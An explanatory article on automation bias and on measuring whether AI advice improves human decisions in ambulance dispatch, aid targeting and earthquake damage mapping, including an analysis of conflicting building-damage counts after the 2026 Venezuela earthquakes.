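# Over-reliance and under-reliance on AI advice in life-and-death resource allocation

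## What automation bias is, and what life-and-death allocation asks of an adviser

An advisory AI system recommends, ranks or flags while a person or organization keeps the power to decide. When resources are scarce, emergency services, hospitals and aid agencies use such systems to rank emergency calls, find districts where buildings have collapsed in satellite images, and select households for food or cash. Following wrong advice or ignoring correct advice can lead to someone's death.

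A dispatcher has one free ambulance and two patients waiting. Patient A is a man of seventy with chest pain. Patient B is a woman of thirty who has fallen from a ladder, and her husband says on the phone that she is getting drowsy. The dispatcher has to triage, which means sorting people by urgency when there is not enough help for everyone at once. Her software reads both call records and puts A first. If she sends the ambulance to A because the software put him first, that is deference. If she would have chosen A anyway, she agrees with the software without deferring to it, though a log would look the same in both cases. Sending the ambulance to B is an override. Compliance is the share of cases in which she and her colleagues do what the software recommends, and whether 90% compliance is good depends on how good the advice was.

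Suppose that B is bleeding inside the skull and A has strained a muscle. The software has under-triaged B (rated her as less urgent than she is) and over-triaged A. A dispatcher who follows this wrong advice makes an error of commission. Suppose the software also flags calls that suggest a head injury, but doesn't flag B's. If the dispatcher assumes from the missing flag that B has no head injury, and so misses it, she makes an error of omission.

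| | She follows the advice | She overrides it |
|---|---|---|
| **The advice is right** | Correct reliance: the more urgent patient goes first | Under-reliance: she rejects advice that would have improved the decision |
| **The advice is wrong** | Over-reliance: an error of commission, or of omission where the system was silent | Correct override: her own judgment prevents the error |

The outcome in the bottom right cell is slightly too favorable. Rejecting the wrong patient leaves the right one when there are only two, but a dispatcher with forty patients can see that the top of the list is wrong and still choose badly.

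The table also sorts decisions by hindsight, but deference can be warranted and still end badly. Suppose the software picks the more urgent of two patients in 90 pairs out of 100, and the dispatcher, on her own, in 75. If she knows only what the software knows, she is right to defer, though she will still be wrong about ten times in a hundred. But if the husband's remark about drowsiness never reached the software, she has evidence that the ranking leaves out. Setting that evidence aside because a machine produced the ranking is automation bias, the tendency to give automated output too much weight and contrary evidence too little. Appropriate reliance means following advice when it is better than one's own judgment and overriding it when it is worse. Nobody manages that in every case, but a system can make it easier. It can attach a confidence to its advice, which helps if the confidence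 is well calibrated, meaning that advice given with 80% confidence is right about 80% of the time. It can also use deferral, which means handing the case to the dispatcher without a recommendation.

### From the cockpit to the clinic

These ideas come from aviation. In a cockpit study first published in 1998, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues described automation bias as using automated cues in place of looking for information and thinking it through. Their pilots flew scenarios designed to allow both kinds of error. When the pilots later described how they had made their decisions, they tended to "remember" cues that they had expected to see but that had not been there.

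A laboratory experiment from the same programme is easier to interpret because it had a control group. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes eighty students doing a simplified flight task. They had to keep a symbol on a moving target, press a button at each waypoint on a map, and press another when a gauge went into the red. Half of them had an automated aid that announced these events and told them what to do. The experimenter warned this half that the aid could fail but the gauges and the map never did. Over 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction on six more. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, compared with 0.18 for students without it. The aided students also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, even though accurate gauges were on the same screen.

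The aided group still did better overall, with 88.67 correct responses out of 100 against 83.68. The aid introduced errors that were rare without it, but it prevented more errors than it introduced. The students deferred to the aid in particular cases even though they underestimated its overall reliability, putting it at about 81% when it was 94%, so blind faith does not explain the result.

In a follow-up with 144 students, Skitka found that crews of two made as many errors of both kinds as students working alone, and that putting the word "Verify" beside each instruction made no difference. Explaining the two errors beforehand lowered the number of wrong instructions followed from 3.84 to 2.59 out of six, but did not change the number of omissions.

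Parasuraman and Riley (1997) distinguished misuse of automation, which is over-reliance, from disuse, which is neglect of automation that would have helped. They argued that disuse commonly comes from false alarms, which often occur because whoever set the alarm did not consider how rare the condition is. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in Automation*, gave examples of both. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* relied on a faulty navigation system while the ship drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground. As an example of disuse, operators in paper mills rejected automated controllers and lost much of their benefit.

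Lee and See also distinguished two ways trust can fail to match a system's ability. A person may trust the system too much or too little, or their trust may have poor resolution, meaning that it barely changes when the system's ability changes a great deal. Suppose the dispatcher's software is excellent on chest pain and poor on falls, but she trusts it moderately on both. Her trust is about right on average, but too low for chest pain calls and too high for falls.

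Medical researchers took up the subject later. In *Automation bias*, Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt (2011) reviewed 74 studies from several fields, focusing on healthcare. They noted that most research found decision support improved performance overall, but that researchers often failed to recognise the new errors it introduced.

Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017), in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, measured both the benefit of correct alerts and the harm of incorrect ones. They asked 120 medical students to prescribe for nine simulated patients, each with one drug on the list that the patient should never receive. With no software checking, students missed the dangerous drug in 49.1% of scenarios. Correct alerts reduced that to 8.3%. In a third set of scenarios, the software did not flag the dangerous drug and warned against a safe one. Students then missed the dangerous drug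 in 77.8% of scenarios and withheld the safe one in 64.3%, even though they could open a drug reference with one click and had been told to trust it over the alerts.

On these figures, if the students' behaviour stayed the same, the software would have had to fail in nearly six out of ten scenarios before they missed more dangerous drugs with it than without it. So even automation bias this strong does little to justify switching an adviser off. It is a strong reason to find out where the adviser fails, because people will do worse there than they would on their own.

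### Automation bias with current AI

Most of the early systems followed fixed rules. Romeo and Conti (2025), in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, reviewed 35 experiments from the preceding ten years, with 19,774 participants in total, and found that the pattern broadly holds for AI too. More surprisingly, the explanations that designers often add to help users spot mistakes did not improve accuracy in many of the experiments, and in some they raised trust in advice that was wrong. The work of checking the advice helped more than explanations did.

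Three of the 35 experiments found no automation bias. Participants, including police officers and mental-health professionals, accepted advice that matched what they already thought and resisted advice that did not. Romeo and Conti are not persuaded that these findings rule out automation bias, and they cite radiologists who rated AI advice as poor but relied on it anyway. In one of the three studies, participants deciding on teachers' contracts were more willing to follow a negative recommendation when the teacher had a Moroccan-sounding name. If people allocating resources override advice mainly when it conflicts with their expectations, they will not catch errors that fit those expectations.

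The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) concludes that automation bias persists with newer AI tools and that its size varies with the task, the interface and who is accountable. In one experiment it cites, 2,784 participants labelled data with the help of AI suggestions. They corrected fewer of the wrong suggestions when a correction took extra effort or when they already had a favourable view of AI. The report notes that researchers mainly lack long-term studies and access to data on real use.

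At least one trial has directly tested automation bias with a chatbot. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), 44 physicians in Pakistan who had taken a 20-hour course on using AI diagnosed six written cases and could choose whether to consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. Those who received unaltered advice scored 84.9%, while those whose advice contained planted errors in three of the six cases scored 73.3%. Far better models have since replaced ChatGPT-4o, but because the experimenters planted the errors, the trial measured how physicians responded to bad advice rather than how accurate the model was. It had no group working without advice, so it cannot show whether half-wrong advice is worse than none. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, calls it plausible that fluent, assured prose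 makes the bias stronger than a bare alert would, but found no study that had tested this directly.

Better models will give wrong advice less often, but they may also make each remaining error harder to catch. Romeo and Conti report from earlier work that users check a system's advice less once they trust it. Another 2026 review, *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, found that experienced clinicians trusted AI less than their juniors did, which is sensible because juniors have more to gain from it. But individual clinicians often could not tell a correct recommendation from an incorrect one, which is close to Lee and See's problem of resolution.

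Researchers disagree about whether emphasizing users' accountability reduces automation bias. Goddard and colleagues list it among the things that do, but Romeo and Conti find no good evidence for this. Mosier and colleagues' cockpit study may explain the disagreement. Telling pilots that they were accountable did not significantly change their performance, but pilots who already felt accountable checked more and made fewer errors. Perhaps careful people tend both to feel accountable and to check, in which case telling others that they are accountable will achieve little.

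### What scarcity changes

In most of these experiments the cases were independent, so a student who withheld a safe drug from one patient did not affect the next. But a dispatcher who sends an ambulance to A cannot send it to B, so over-triaging A delays B. Nobody is worse off if the software overrates every patient by the same amount, because their order stays the same, but if it overrates only patients with chest pain, everyone else waits longer. The dispatcher therefore cannot judge the advice about A from A's case alone.

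The errors also differ in severity. Suppose that leaving a critical patient without an ambulance is twenty times as bad as sending one where nobody needs it. Then the dispatcher should send one whenever the chance that the patient is critical exceeds 1 in 21, or about 5%, where the expected harm of sending equals that of not sending. A system built on that reasoning will rightly raise many false alarms.

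Sensitivity is the share of critical cases that a system flags, and specificity is the share of non-critical cases that it leaves unflagged. The base rate is the share of all cases that are critical. Positive predictive value is the share of the system's alerts that are correct, and it depends on the other three. If 20 of 1,000 calls are critical, the base rate is 2%. A system with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95% would flag 18 of those 20 calls, along with 49 of the 980 non-critical ones, so its positive predictive value would be 18 out of 67, or 27%. If one call in five were critical, the same system would have a positive predictive value of 82%.

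A dispatcher who dismissed all 67 alerts would be right nearly three times in four, but she would leave 18 critical patients waiting. Disuse can therefore feel like good judgment to her. The harm from a false alarm also depends on how scarce crews are. On a quiet night it wastes some fuel and a crew's time, but on a busy night it delays another patient by ten minutes, so the right threshold may change within a day.

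Experience would correct some of this if people who work with an adviser saw its misses as readily as its false alarms, but misses are harder to see. The crew that reaches A and finds a strained muscle reports it within half an hour, but nobody observes what an earlier ambulance would have done for B. An aid agency that visits the households on its list will learn that some did not need the food, but it may never visit the ones it left off. If a developer retrains the model only on those who received help, the next version will also lack information about the misses.

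Ranking patients by need requires a value judgment about what need means. The dispatcher might owe the ambulance to the patient most likely to die, the one for whom ten minutes make the most difference, or the one who has waited longest, and these can be three different people. Sensors can't measure need directly, so the software uses a proxy, a measurable quantity such as a vital-signs score or predicted spending. Its advice may be wrong because it mispredicts the proxy, or because the proxy doesn't match need, even if the prediction is perfect. If patient A is more likely to die whatever anyone does, and patient B will live only if the ambulance comes now, a perfect forecast of death puts A first. A dispatcher who sends the ambulance to B because B can be saved is disagreeing about the goal, not under-relying on the forecast. An auditor who counts every override of an accurate forecast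 as an error will mark her down anyway.

Any of this can go wrong at five points between the model and the patient: the output, the display, the reader, the decision and the audit. The model might estimate a 52% chance that A is the more urgent and a 48% chance that B is. The display might then show A in red at the top of the list and B below in grey, which hides most of the uncertainty. The dispatcher reading it has information the model lacks, such as the husband's remark, but her workload and her memory of last week's false alarms may also affect her judgement. She decides to send the vehicle to B. An audit later compares the advice, the decision and the outcome, which it can do fairly only if the log includes the 52% estimate and her reason for choosing B.

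## How to measure whether advice improves decisions

Neither an advisory system's accuracy nor how often people follow it shows whether decisions improved, though both are easy to measure. Suppose two dispatchers each receive advice on 100 pairs of patients from software that picks the more urgent patient in 85 of them, and each overrides it ten times. One overrides only wrong advice and sends the ambulance to the right patient 95 times. Her colleague overrides only correct advice and is right 75 times. In both cases, the software's accuracy is 85% and compliance is 90%. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure reliance, similarly objects that common measures of how often people adopt AI advice don't account for whether the advice was correct.

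### The accuracy of the person and the software together

A better measure counts final decisions separately for right and wrong advice. Let p be the share of cases in which the advice is right. Let c be how often the person ends up right when the advice is right, and w how often the person ends up right when the advice is wrong. Their accuracy together, or team accuracy, is

T = pc + (1 − p)w.

The baseline for T is h, the person's accuracy without advice. Suppose a dispatcher has h = 0.75, c = 0.95 and w = 0.20, so she nearly always follows correct advice but decides correctly in only one case in five when the advice is wrong. If p = 0.85, then T = 0.85 × 0.95 + 0.15 × 0.20, or about 0.84. The software has raised her accuracy by about nine percentage points. But the software alone would have scored 0.85, so her involvement adds a little over one wrong decision per hundred cases.

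Advice helps her only if T exceeds h, which requires

p > (h − w)/(c − w) = 0.55/0.75, or about 0.73.

Software that was right 70% of the time would lower her accuracy from 75% to 72.5%. Their combined accuracy, T, exceeds the software's own accuracy, p, only when p is below w/(1 − c + w), which is 0.80 here. So she and the software do better together than either would alone only when the software's accuracy is between 73% and 80%, and the gain is at most 1.25 percentage points.

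The break-even point depends heavily on w. If wrong advice did no harm, w would equal h and the break-even point would be zero. Tasks where advice is easy to check may come close to this. In *Effects of machine learning errors on human decision-making*, participants searched images for a target letter using boxes that supposedly came from a machine learning model. Participants could verify the boxes by looking carefully, and on trials that contained a target, the boxes improved performance even when they were right only half the time.

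Checking a mammogram is harder. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions from a simulated AI. Inexperienced readers were right 79.7% of the time when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced readers were right 82.3% and 45.5% of the time, respectively. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong, so w may differ in ordinary practice.

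Some studies measure how much accuracy changes after correct and incorrect advice. These changes can be used to calculate the break-even point, which is how often the advice must be right to avoid lowering accuracy overall. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, participants interpreted radiographs before and after seeing AI feedback. Their accuracy rose by 13.4 points when the AI was correct and fell by 4.8 when it was incorrect. At those rates, the feedback raises accuracy overall if it is right more than 4.8/(13.4 + 4.8) of the time, or about 26%. Students gained 13.0 points and lost 9.6, so their break-even point was about 42%.

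### Who wins the disagreements

Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, proved a condition for a human-AI team to outperform both of its members. If the team always accepts an answer on which the person and the AI agree, its advantage depends on how it settles their disagreements. The person must be right in more than half of the disagreements where the team adopts the person's answer, and the same must hold for the AI. Overall accuracy cannot guarantee this.

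They tested the condition on seven clinical studies in which clinicians gave a diagnosis, saw the AI's answer and then gave a final diagnosis. Their published counts yield the following values:

| Study | h (clinician alone) | p (AI alone) | c | w | T (together) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee MRI | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.66 | 0.77 |
| Heart tracings (ECG) | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0.83 | 0.29 | 0.66 |
| Spinal X-rays | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.89 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
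| Endoscopy: bleeding risk | 0.73 | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.49 | 0.78 |
| Endoscopy: inflammatory lesions | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.90 | 0.39 | 0.80 |
| Endoscopy: ulcerative colitis | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.63 | 0.84 |
| Endoscopy: colorectal lesions | 0.77 | 0.73 | 0.95 | 0.42 | 0.80 |

Clinicians were more accurate with AI advice than without it in all seven studies, though only barely for knee MRI. Clinicians with advice were also more accurate than the AI alone in only three studies, and in all three the unaided clinicians were already more accurate than the AI. The X-ray study has the largest gain and a w of 0.86, but it is also the smallest study, with 288 decisions.

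In the four studies together, clinicians made far more errors by ignoring good advice than by accepting bad advice, which is under-reliance. When they were right and the AI was wrong, they kept their answer in 1,019 of 1,188 cases (86%), but when they were wrong and the AI was right, they switched in only 677 of 2,016 (34%). Campagner and colleagues, who report these counts, instead attribute the four failures to a "dominance trap", in which a strong AI discourages people from correcting it. Committing to a diagnosis before seeing the AI's may have made the clinicians stubborn, so they might have deferred more if the AI's answer had come first.

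### How accurate the software has to be

The break-even accuracy of 0.73 depends on c and w staying fixed as p changes. But w may fall as p rises, since people check a trusted system less and its remaining errors may be harder to spot. If the dispatcher's software improved from 85% to 88% accuracy and she stopped catching any of its errors, T would still be 0.84 despite the improvement.

The display also affects c and w. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) reports an experiment in which people checked factual claims with an AI assistant. On claims where the AI had low confidence, showing people only the evidence it had found, without its verdict, raised accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% when the verdict was correct. When the verdict was incorrect, accuracy did not fall (61.5% without the evidence, 64.0% with it). *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) describes another experiment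 on low-confidence items, in which one form of AI assistance raised accuracy by 17.4 points when the AI was right and did not significantly change it when the AI was wrong. An evaluator therefore has to measure c and w again after changing the model or the display.

Tajima (2026), in *Theoretical Exploration of Error Thresholds for Clinical AI Decision Support in Nursing*, simulated how accurate an AI must be to keep nurses' error rates below a given threshold when reliance rises by about two points for every ten-point rise in AI accuracy. Novices on complex tasks kept their error rate below 10% only if the AI was right at least 89% of the time, and below 20% only if it was right at least 78% of the time. For experienced nurses on simple tasks, the corresponding figures were 81% and 54%.

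The 89% accuracy requirement follows mostly from arithmetic. The simulated novices follow about 94% of the advice on complex tasks, so they make errors nearly as often as the AI does, and an error rate below 10% requires an AI that is right about nine times in ten. The main version of the model also assumes that a nurse who rejects the advice is always right. When Tajima instead assumed that nurses working alone were right 60% of the time, the required accuracy rose from 89% to 92%. Correcting wrong advice has a larger effect. In a version of the model where nurses overturned half of the wrong recommendations they would otherwise have followed, the accuracy needed for a 20% error rate fell from 78% to 52%.

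Tajima fitted the link between accuracy and reliance to three experiments in which 3,502 crowdworkers predicted whether people at speed-dating events would want to see each other again. None of the behavioural data came from nursing. Tajima calls the thresholds illustrative and puts more weight on their order, in which novices on complex tasks need the most accurate AI. But that order follows largely from effects of experience and complexity that Tajima set on theoretical grounds, not from data. A hospital could use the method with its own measurements, but it has no good reason to adopt 0.89 as a standard.

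### When errors have different costs

T counts every error equally, even though leaving a critical patient to wait is much worse than sending a crew for nothing. Researchers can report the two errors separately, as *Diagnostic accuracy of artificial intelligence-assisted radiology assessment of cancer* does. Across 23 studies, clinicians' sensitivity was 66% without AI and 79% with it, and their specificity was 82% and 87%, though the overall difference was not statistically significant. When advice improves one measure but worsens the other, whether it improves decisions overall depends on how much harm each type of error does.

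Let B be the benefit of a needed response and C the cost of a needless one. If the probability of need is q, responding gains qB on average and loses (1 − q)C. So it is worth responding to an alert when

q > C/(B + C).

The 5% threshold in the earlier ambulance example comes from setting B = 20C in this rule. The rule also applies to software that flags possible cardiac arrests during emergency calls.

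In *The threshold model revisited*, Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018) trace the rule to the physicians Pauker and Kassirer, who defined B as the difference between a sick patient's outcome with treatment and without it. People can easily overstate B by forgetting that treated patients may still do badly. *Three myths about risk thresholds for prediction models* gives an example in which an undetected disease causes 95 units of harm, a detected and treated one 15, and a needless intervention 5. B is therefore 95 − 15 = 80, and the threshold is 5/(5 + 80), or about 6%.

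The rule needs changing when the model predicts the outcome that the response should prevent. Suppose the dispatcher's software estimates a patient's risk of dying if no ambulance comes, an ambulance prevents half of these deaths, and every hundred dispatches cause one death among other patients. The dispatcher should follow Djulbegovic and colleagues in dividing the harm by the share of deaths prevented, and send the ambulance when the predicted risk exceeds 0.01/0.5, or 2%.

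All of this assumes there are enough ambulances. Say that five patients have a 60%, 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% chance of needing one. With a threshold of 5%, all five should get an ambulance. If there are only three ambulances, the threshold can't determine who gets them, so the dispatcher has to rank the patients. If the patient at 20% would benefit twice as much as the patient at 30% if they needed it, the last ambulance should go to the patient at 20%, because 0.20 × 2 is more than 0.30 × 1.

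Fischer-Abaigar, Kern and Perdomo (2025), in *The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off*, measure the value of an aid programme's policy as the share of the worst-off whom it reaches. The best policy ranks people by their probability of being among the worst-off and serves them in that order until capacity runs out. An agency that wants to find the poorest 5% of households but can visit only 1% will reach at most a fifth of them, even with perfect predictions.

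They then compared better prediction with more capacity. In their model, if the predictions explain between 15% and 85% of the variation in people's outcomes and capacity is no larger than the group in need, a small increase in capacity does at least as much good as an equal increase in the share of variation explained. They found much the same pattern in data on German jobseekers. An extra caseworker may cost more than a better model, so the agency still has to compare prices, but an evaluation that compares only two versions of a model leaves out the option of hiring a caseworker.

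Scarcity also reduces the benefit of an accurate model. Singh, Shah and Vickers (2023), in *Assessing the net benefit of machine learning models*, calculated how much of a model's benefit remains when an intensive care unit has only three free beds. Converting surgical beds for very high-risk patients recovered some of the loss, but made each false positive worse. *Expected clinical utility of automatable prediction models*, which deals with palliative care, based the alert threshold on the desired number of alerts. It also accounted for clinicians who would act without an alert, which lowered its estimate of what the model adds.

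For a dispatcher with a fixed number of ambulances, the equivalent of comparing T with h and p is comparing the list she would make alone, the list the software makes, and the list she finally acts on. The best list reaches the most patients in need, weighted by how much they stand to benefit. Each override replaces one patient with another, so the evaluator has to know what happened to both, but audits often lack outcomes for people who received nothing.

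### Too much trust, or trust in the wrong cases

Counting errors can also lead to the wrong diagnosis of a team's problem. The dispatcher with a T of 0.84 makes about 16 errors in 100 cases. She would have made only 15 if she had accepted all the advice, which suggests that she should have relied on the software more. Her error count looks like over-reliance because 12 of her errors came from accepting wrong advice.

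Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, resolve this contradiction by asking what a perfectly rational person could have achieved with the same information. They define reliance as the probability that a person follows the AI's recommendation when it differs from their own judgment. Suppose the dispatcher and her software disagree on 100 pairs of patients, 50 involving chest pain and 50 involving falls. The software is right about 45 of the chest pain pairs and 15 of the fall pairs, and she is right about the rest. Within each group, she cannot tell which pairs the software got wrong.

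| What she does | Right decisions out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Always follows the software | 60 |
| Follows it in 40 chest pain cases and 20 falls (her actual behaviour) | 64 |
| Follows it in all 50 chest pain cases and 10 falls | 76 |
| Follows it in all 50 chest pain cases and no falls | 80 |

The best she can do is 80 correct decisions, 20 more than she would get by always following the software. She relies on it 60 times when 50 would be ideal. She could still have reached 76 by picking the right 60 cases, so relying on it too often loses her only 4 correct decisions. Guo and colleagues call this the reliance loss. She actually gets 64, and the remaining gap of 12 is the discrimination loss, which comes from failing to tell where the software is better than she is. This matches Lee and See's idea of poor resolution. Telling her to trust the software less would fix the reliance loss, which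 is the smaller of the two.

Guo and colleagues reanalysed three published experiments. In one, people answered law school admission questions with AI help, and the original researchers suspected that explanations made people over-rely on the AI. People did follow the AI more often than was ideal, but this reduced their performance very little. Most of the reduction came from following it on the wrong questions. In another experiment, people tried to spot fake hotel reviews. The AI was so much better at this than the participants that even perfect use of their judgment would have added almost nothing to its score.

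The method requires the person's own answer before the advice, and an estimate of how likely the person and the AI each are to be right given everything on the screen. When every case is a different text, treating the sample as the true distribution of cases exaggerates how well anyone could have done. Guo and colleagues used an estimate of this kind, then checked it against a more cautious one and reached the same conclusions.

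### What the meta-analyses found

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Every experiment measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. The paper reports differences as Hedges' g, the gap between two averages in standard deviations. On average, people with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.23).

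That second baseline is demanding, since an organization may not know in advance whether its staff or its software will do better. The averages also obscure a large difference between cases. The combination beat both people and the AI when people were the better of the two (g = 0.46), but did worse than the AI when the AI was better (g = −0.54). In one of the experiments, for example, the AI was right 73% of the time on each of two tasks. People classifying bird images scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI, while people judging hotel reviews scored 55% alone and 69% with it. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI on it, which would mean they have low discrimination loss.

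*Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025), a re-analysis of the same data, reaches a more optimistic conclusion about experiments that gave people explanations and feedback on how their decisions turned out. Dispatchers rarely see their misses, so they seldom get that feedback.

The newest synthesis covers generative AI. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) used AI agents to find and screen studies and extract their results, which produced 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers by late October 2026. The pattern was the same as before. People did better with AI than alone (g = 0.53), but the combination did worse than whichever of the person or the AI was better alone (g = −0.35). Only 171 of the effect sizes came from experiments that tested the AI alone, so most of this research cannot show how much the person's involvement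 helped or hurt. The researchers audited just 30 papers at each stage, and errors by the agents could have affected the totals.

Vaccaro and colleagues also found that explanations were associated with larger gains over people working without AI, whereas in 2024 they had found no significant effect. Results were also better when people and AI did separate parts of a task, even when compared with the stronger of the two working alone. Experiments that divided the work may have differed in other ways, so controlled trials are needed to establish whether the division itself helped.

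## Damage maps after earthquakes and storms

A damage map shows which buildings or neighbourhoods an earthquake or storm has probably wrecked. Relief agencies make these maps from satellite or drone images, often with AI, because inspectors on foot need weeks to cover a city. A search coordinator might use one to decide which district gets the next rescue team, and a housing official to decide which homes engineers inspect first. A coordinator who doubts the map often has nobody to ask, because disasters can cut communications. After the Venezuelan earthquakes of June 2026, connectivity losses in the state of La Guaira reached 90%, according to the World Bank's *Global Rapid Post-Disaster Damage Estimation (GRADE) Report* (2026).

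### From an image to a decision

The Humanitarian OpenStreetMap Team (HOT), a nonprofit that organizes volunteer mapping for aid work, describes its damage-mapping process for Venezuela on the page of its public dataset, *2026 Venezuela earthquake*. HOT starts with two satellite images of the same place, taken before and after the disaster. Its mapping tool, fAIr, traces the outline of every building on the earlier image, since a collapsed building may no longer have one. A second model compares the two images inside each outline and grades the building as undamaged, slightly damaged, badly damaged or destroyed. HOT then groups the results by neighbourhood, asks volunteers to check them and publishes a map. Someone else, usually in another organization, uses the map to decide where to send a team.

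Mistakes carry over from one step to the next. If the first model overlooks a shack, the second never grades it. If the outlines sit a few metres off, the second model grades a patch of road or garden. Manzini, Perali and Murphy (2025), in *Deploying Rapid Damage Assessments from sUAS Imagery for Disaster Response*, report that misaligned outlines lowered the performance of a model for small-drone images by at least 39.1%, and that people had to move the outlines by hand.

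Most damage maps rely on ordinary photographs taken from above. Cloud and darkness hide the ground, and even a perfect photograph mostly shows roofs. In a "soft-story" building, the ground floor is weaker than the floors above, often because it is open for parking or shops, and it can collapse while the roof stays in one piece. HOT warns that the damage in Caracas was largely of this kind or inside buildings, so it calls its Caracas map a screening aid for people to review. Models can also mistake shadows, debris and changes in vegetation for damage, according to *What deploying AI in humanitarian response teaches us in practice* (Utkar, 2026).

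Radar satellites send out their own radio waves, so they work at night and through cloud. To find damage, analysts often measure coherence, which is how closely the returning waves match between two passes over the same spot. Buildings stay still, so coherence in a city is normally high. Voelker, Milillo and colleagues (2024) explain in *The EEFIT Remote Sensing Reconnaissance Mission for the February 2023 Turkey Earthquakes* that where buildings have collapsed, an image from before the earthquake and one from after it should match less well than two from before it. But coherence also falls for other reasons, such as plant growth, and the pixels can be large. The NASA radar map they used for Turkey had a resolution of 30 metres, so one pixel could cover several houses.

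Damage assessments from optical images and radar can disagree completely. In the part of Caracas that HOT assessed, its optical model flagged 13,827 of 157,252 buildings as damaged to some degree. An experimental radar analysis of the same area detected no damage. A coordinator could not tell from either result how many buildings in Caracas had lost a ground floor.

### What 58,870 and 855 counted

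Two earthquakes, of magnitude 7.2 and 7.5, struck northern Venezuela 39 seconds apart on 24 June 2026. By early August the authorities had confirmed 6,125 deaths, according to Miyamoto International's *Venezuela Earthquake* (2026). Within a week of the earthquakes, newspapers had printed two counts of damaged buildings, one 69 times as large as the other.

The larger count came from Corey Scher and Jamon Van Den Hoek, two researchers in the United States whose analysis NASA published. According to a report by the Spanish news agency EFE, carried by the radio station Zol FM (2026), the European radar satellite Sentinel-1 passed over the area near the epicentre about 45 minutes after the second shock, and over Caracas the next morning. The researchers compared each pass with images from the previous year, merged the results into one map, and estimated that 58,870 buildings were "likely damaged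 or destroyed". An AFP report, which the disaster-alert site RSOE EDIS reproduced as *Over 58,000 buildings likely damaged or destroyed in Venezuela* (2026), includes their warning that the figure was only an indicator and that nobody had verified it on the ground. They had detected "abrupt surface change consistent with damage", so 58,870 is the number of buildings across the affected region at places where the radar signal had changed sharply.

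The smaller count came from Jorge Rodríguez, president of Venezuela's National Assembly, who reported 855 damaged buildings, including 189 that had collapsed completely. Two weeks later, the World Bank reported nearly the same figures, 856 and 190, from the latest official assessments. The count can't have included every damaged building, because the same World Bank report cites damage to more than 900 schools. The World Bank notes that official damage data was limited. The 855 probably covers only the buildings that officials had assessed or heard about by then.

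The radar figure could instead be too high. *The power of data* (UN Development Programme, 2026) puts the number of structures in the affected area at 1.7 million. If the radar analysis covered about that many, wrongly flagging 3.5% of intact buildings would be enough to produce nearly 59,000 flags without any real damage. The earthquakes clearly destroyed buildings, but if only a small share were damaged, most of the flags could still be false alarms.

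Other counts fell in between. The European Union's Copernicus emergency mapping service found more than 3,000 damaged buildings, according to ESA's *How Sentinel-1 measured movement of Venezuela quakes* (2026). By 2 July, HOT's model had flagged 22,069 buildings in six areas, but it graded the damage to 18,409 of them as minor.

| What was counted | Buildings |
|---|---|
| Buildings where the radar signal changed abruptly, across the region | 58,870 |
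| Buildings that HOT's optical model flagged in six areas, including minor damage | 22,069 |
| Buildings that the same model graded as badly damaged or destroyed | 3,660 |
| Damaged buildings in the Copernicus report | more than 3,000 |
| Damaged buildings in the official count | 855 |
| Total collapses in the official count | 189 |

Much of the spread comes from what each organization treated as damage and how much ground it covered. The choice of row matters a great deal to a search coordinator. Pacific Disaster Center's *PDC response to Venezuela Twin Earthquakes (M7.2 + M7.5)* (2026) counts 67 international search-and-rescue teams in the country. Each team would have about three buildings to search if there were 189 collapses, but nearly 900 if it had to check the radar estimate of 58,870 possible cases. The radar estimate was therefore no use for sending a team to a particular building.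 It might still have ranked districts correctly if the false alarms were spread evenly. If they clustered, say on wooded hillsides, they would have drawn teams to the wrong places.

### How news outlets and agencies repeated the figures

EFE's report kept the conditional mood and NASA's statement that nobody had validated the product. CNN Chile's *Unos 59.000 edificios resultaron afectados por los terremotos en Venezuela* (2026) ran the same report under a headline that stated the estimate as fact, although it mentioned a first assessment by NASA. CBS News' *Race to find Venezuela earthquake survivors* (2026) kept the words "may have". Pandey's *Satellite Data* (2026) uses "likely" in the summary but not in the headline.

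Other outlets changed more. Jordan News' *Venezuela Earthquakes Damaged or Destroyed Over 58,000 Buildings* quotes the researchers' sentence without the word "likely", but keeps their description of the assessment as preliminary. Acento's *La NASA contabiliza 59 mil edificios afectados por los terremotos en Venezuela* (2026) states in its headline that NASA counted the buildings, and its summary describes radar images as "confirming" a strip of destruction more than 200 kilometres long. Bernama's *Venezuela Earthquakes May Have Damaged Nearly 59,000 Buildings* first credits the estimate to researchers at NASA and only later to Oregon State University.

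News reports also differed on the official count. AFP included the 189 collapsed buildings in the 855, but Cooper, writing with wire reports, gave 855 damaged buildings and "another 189" that collapsed, which would make 1,044.

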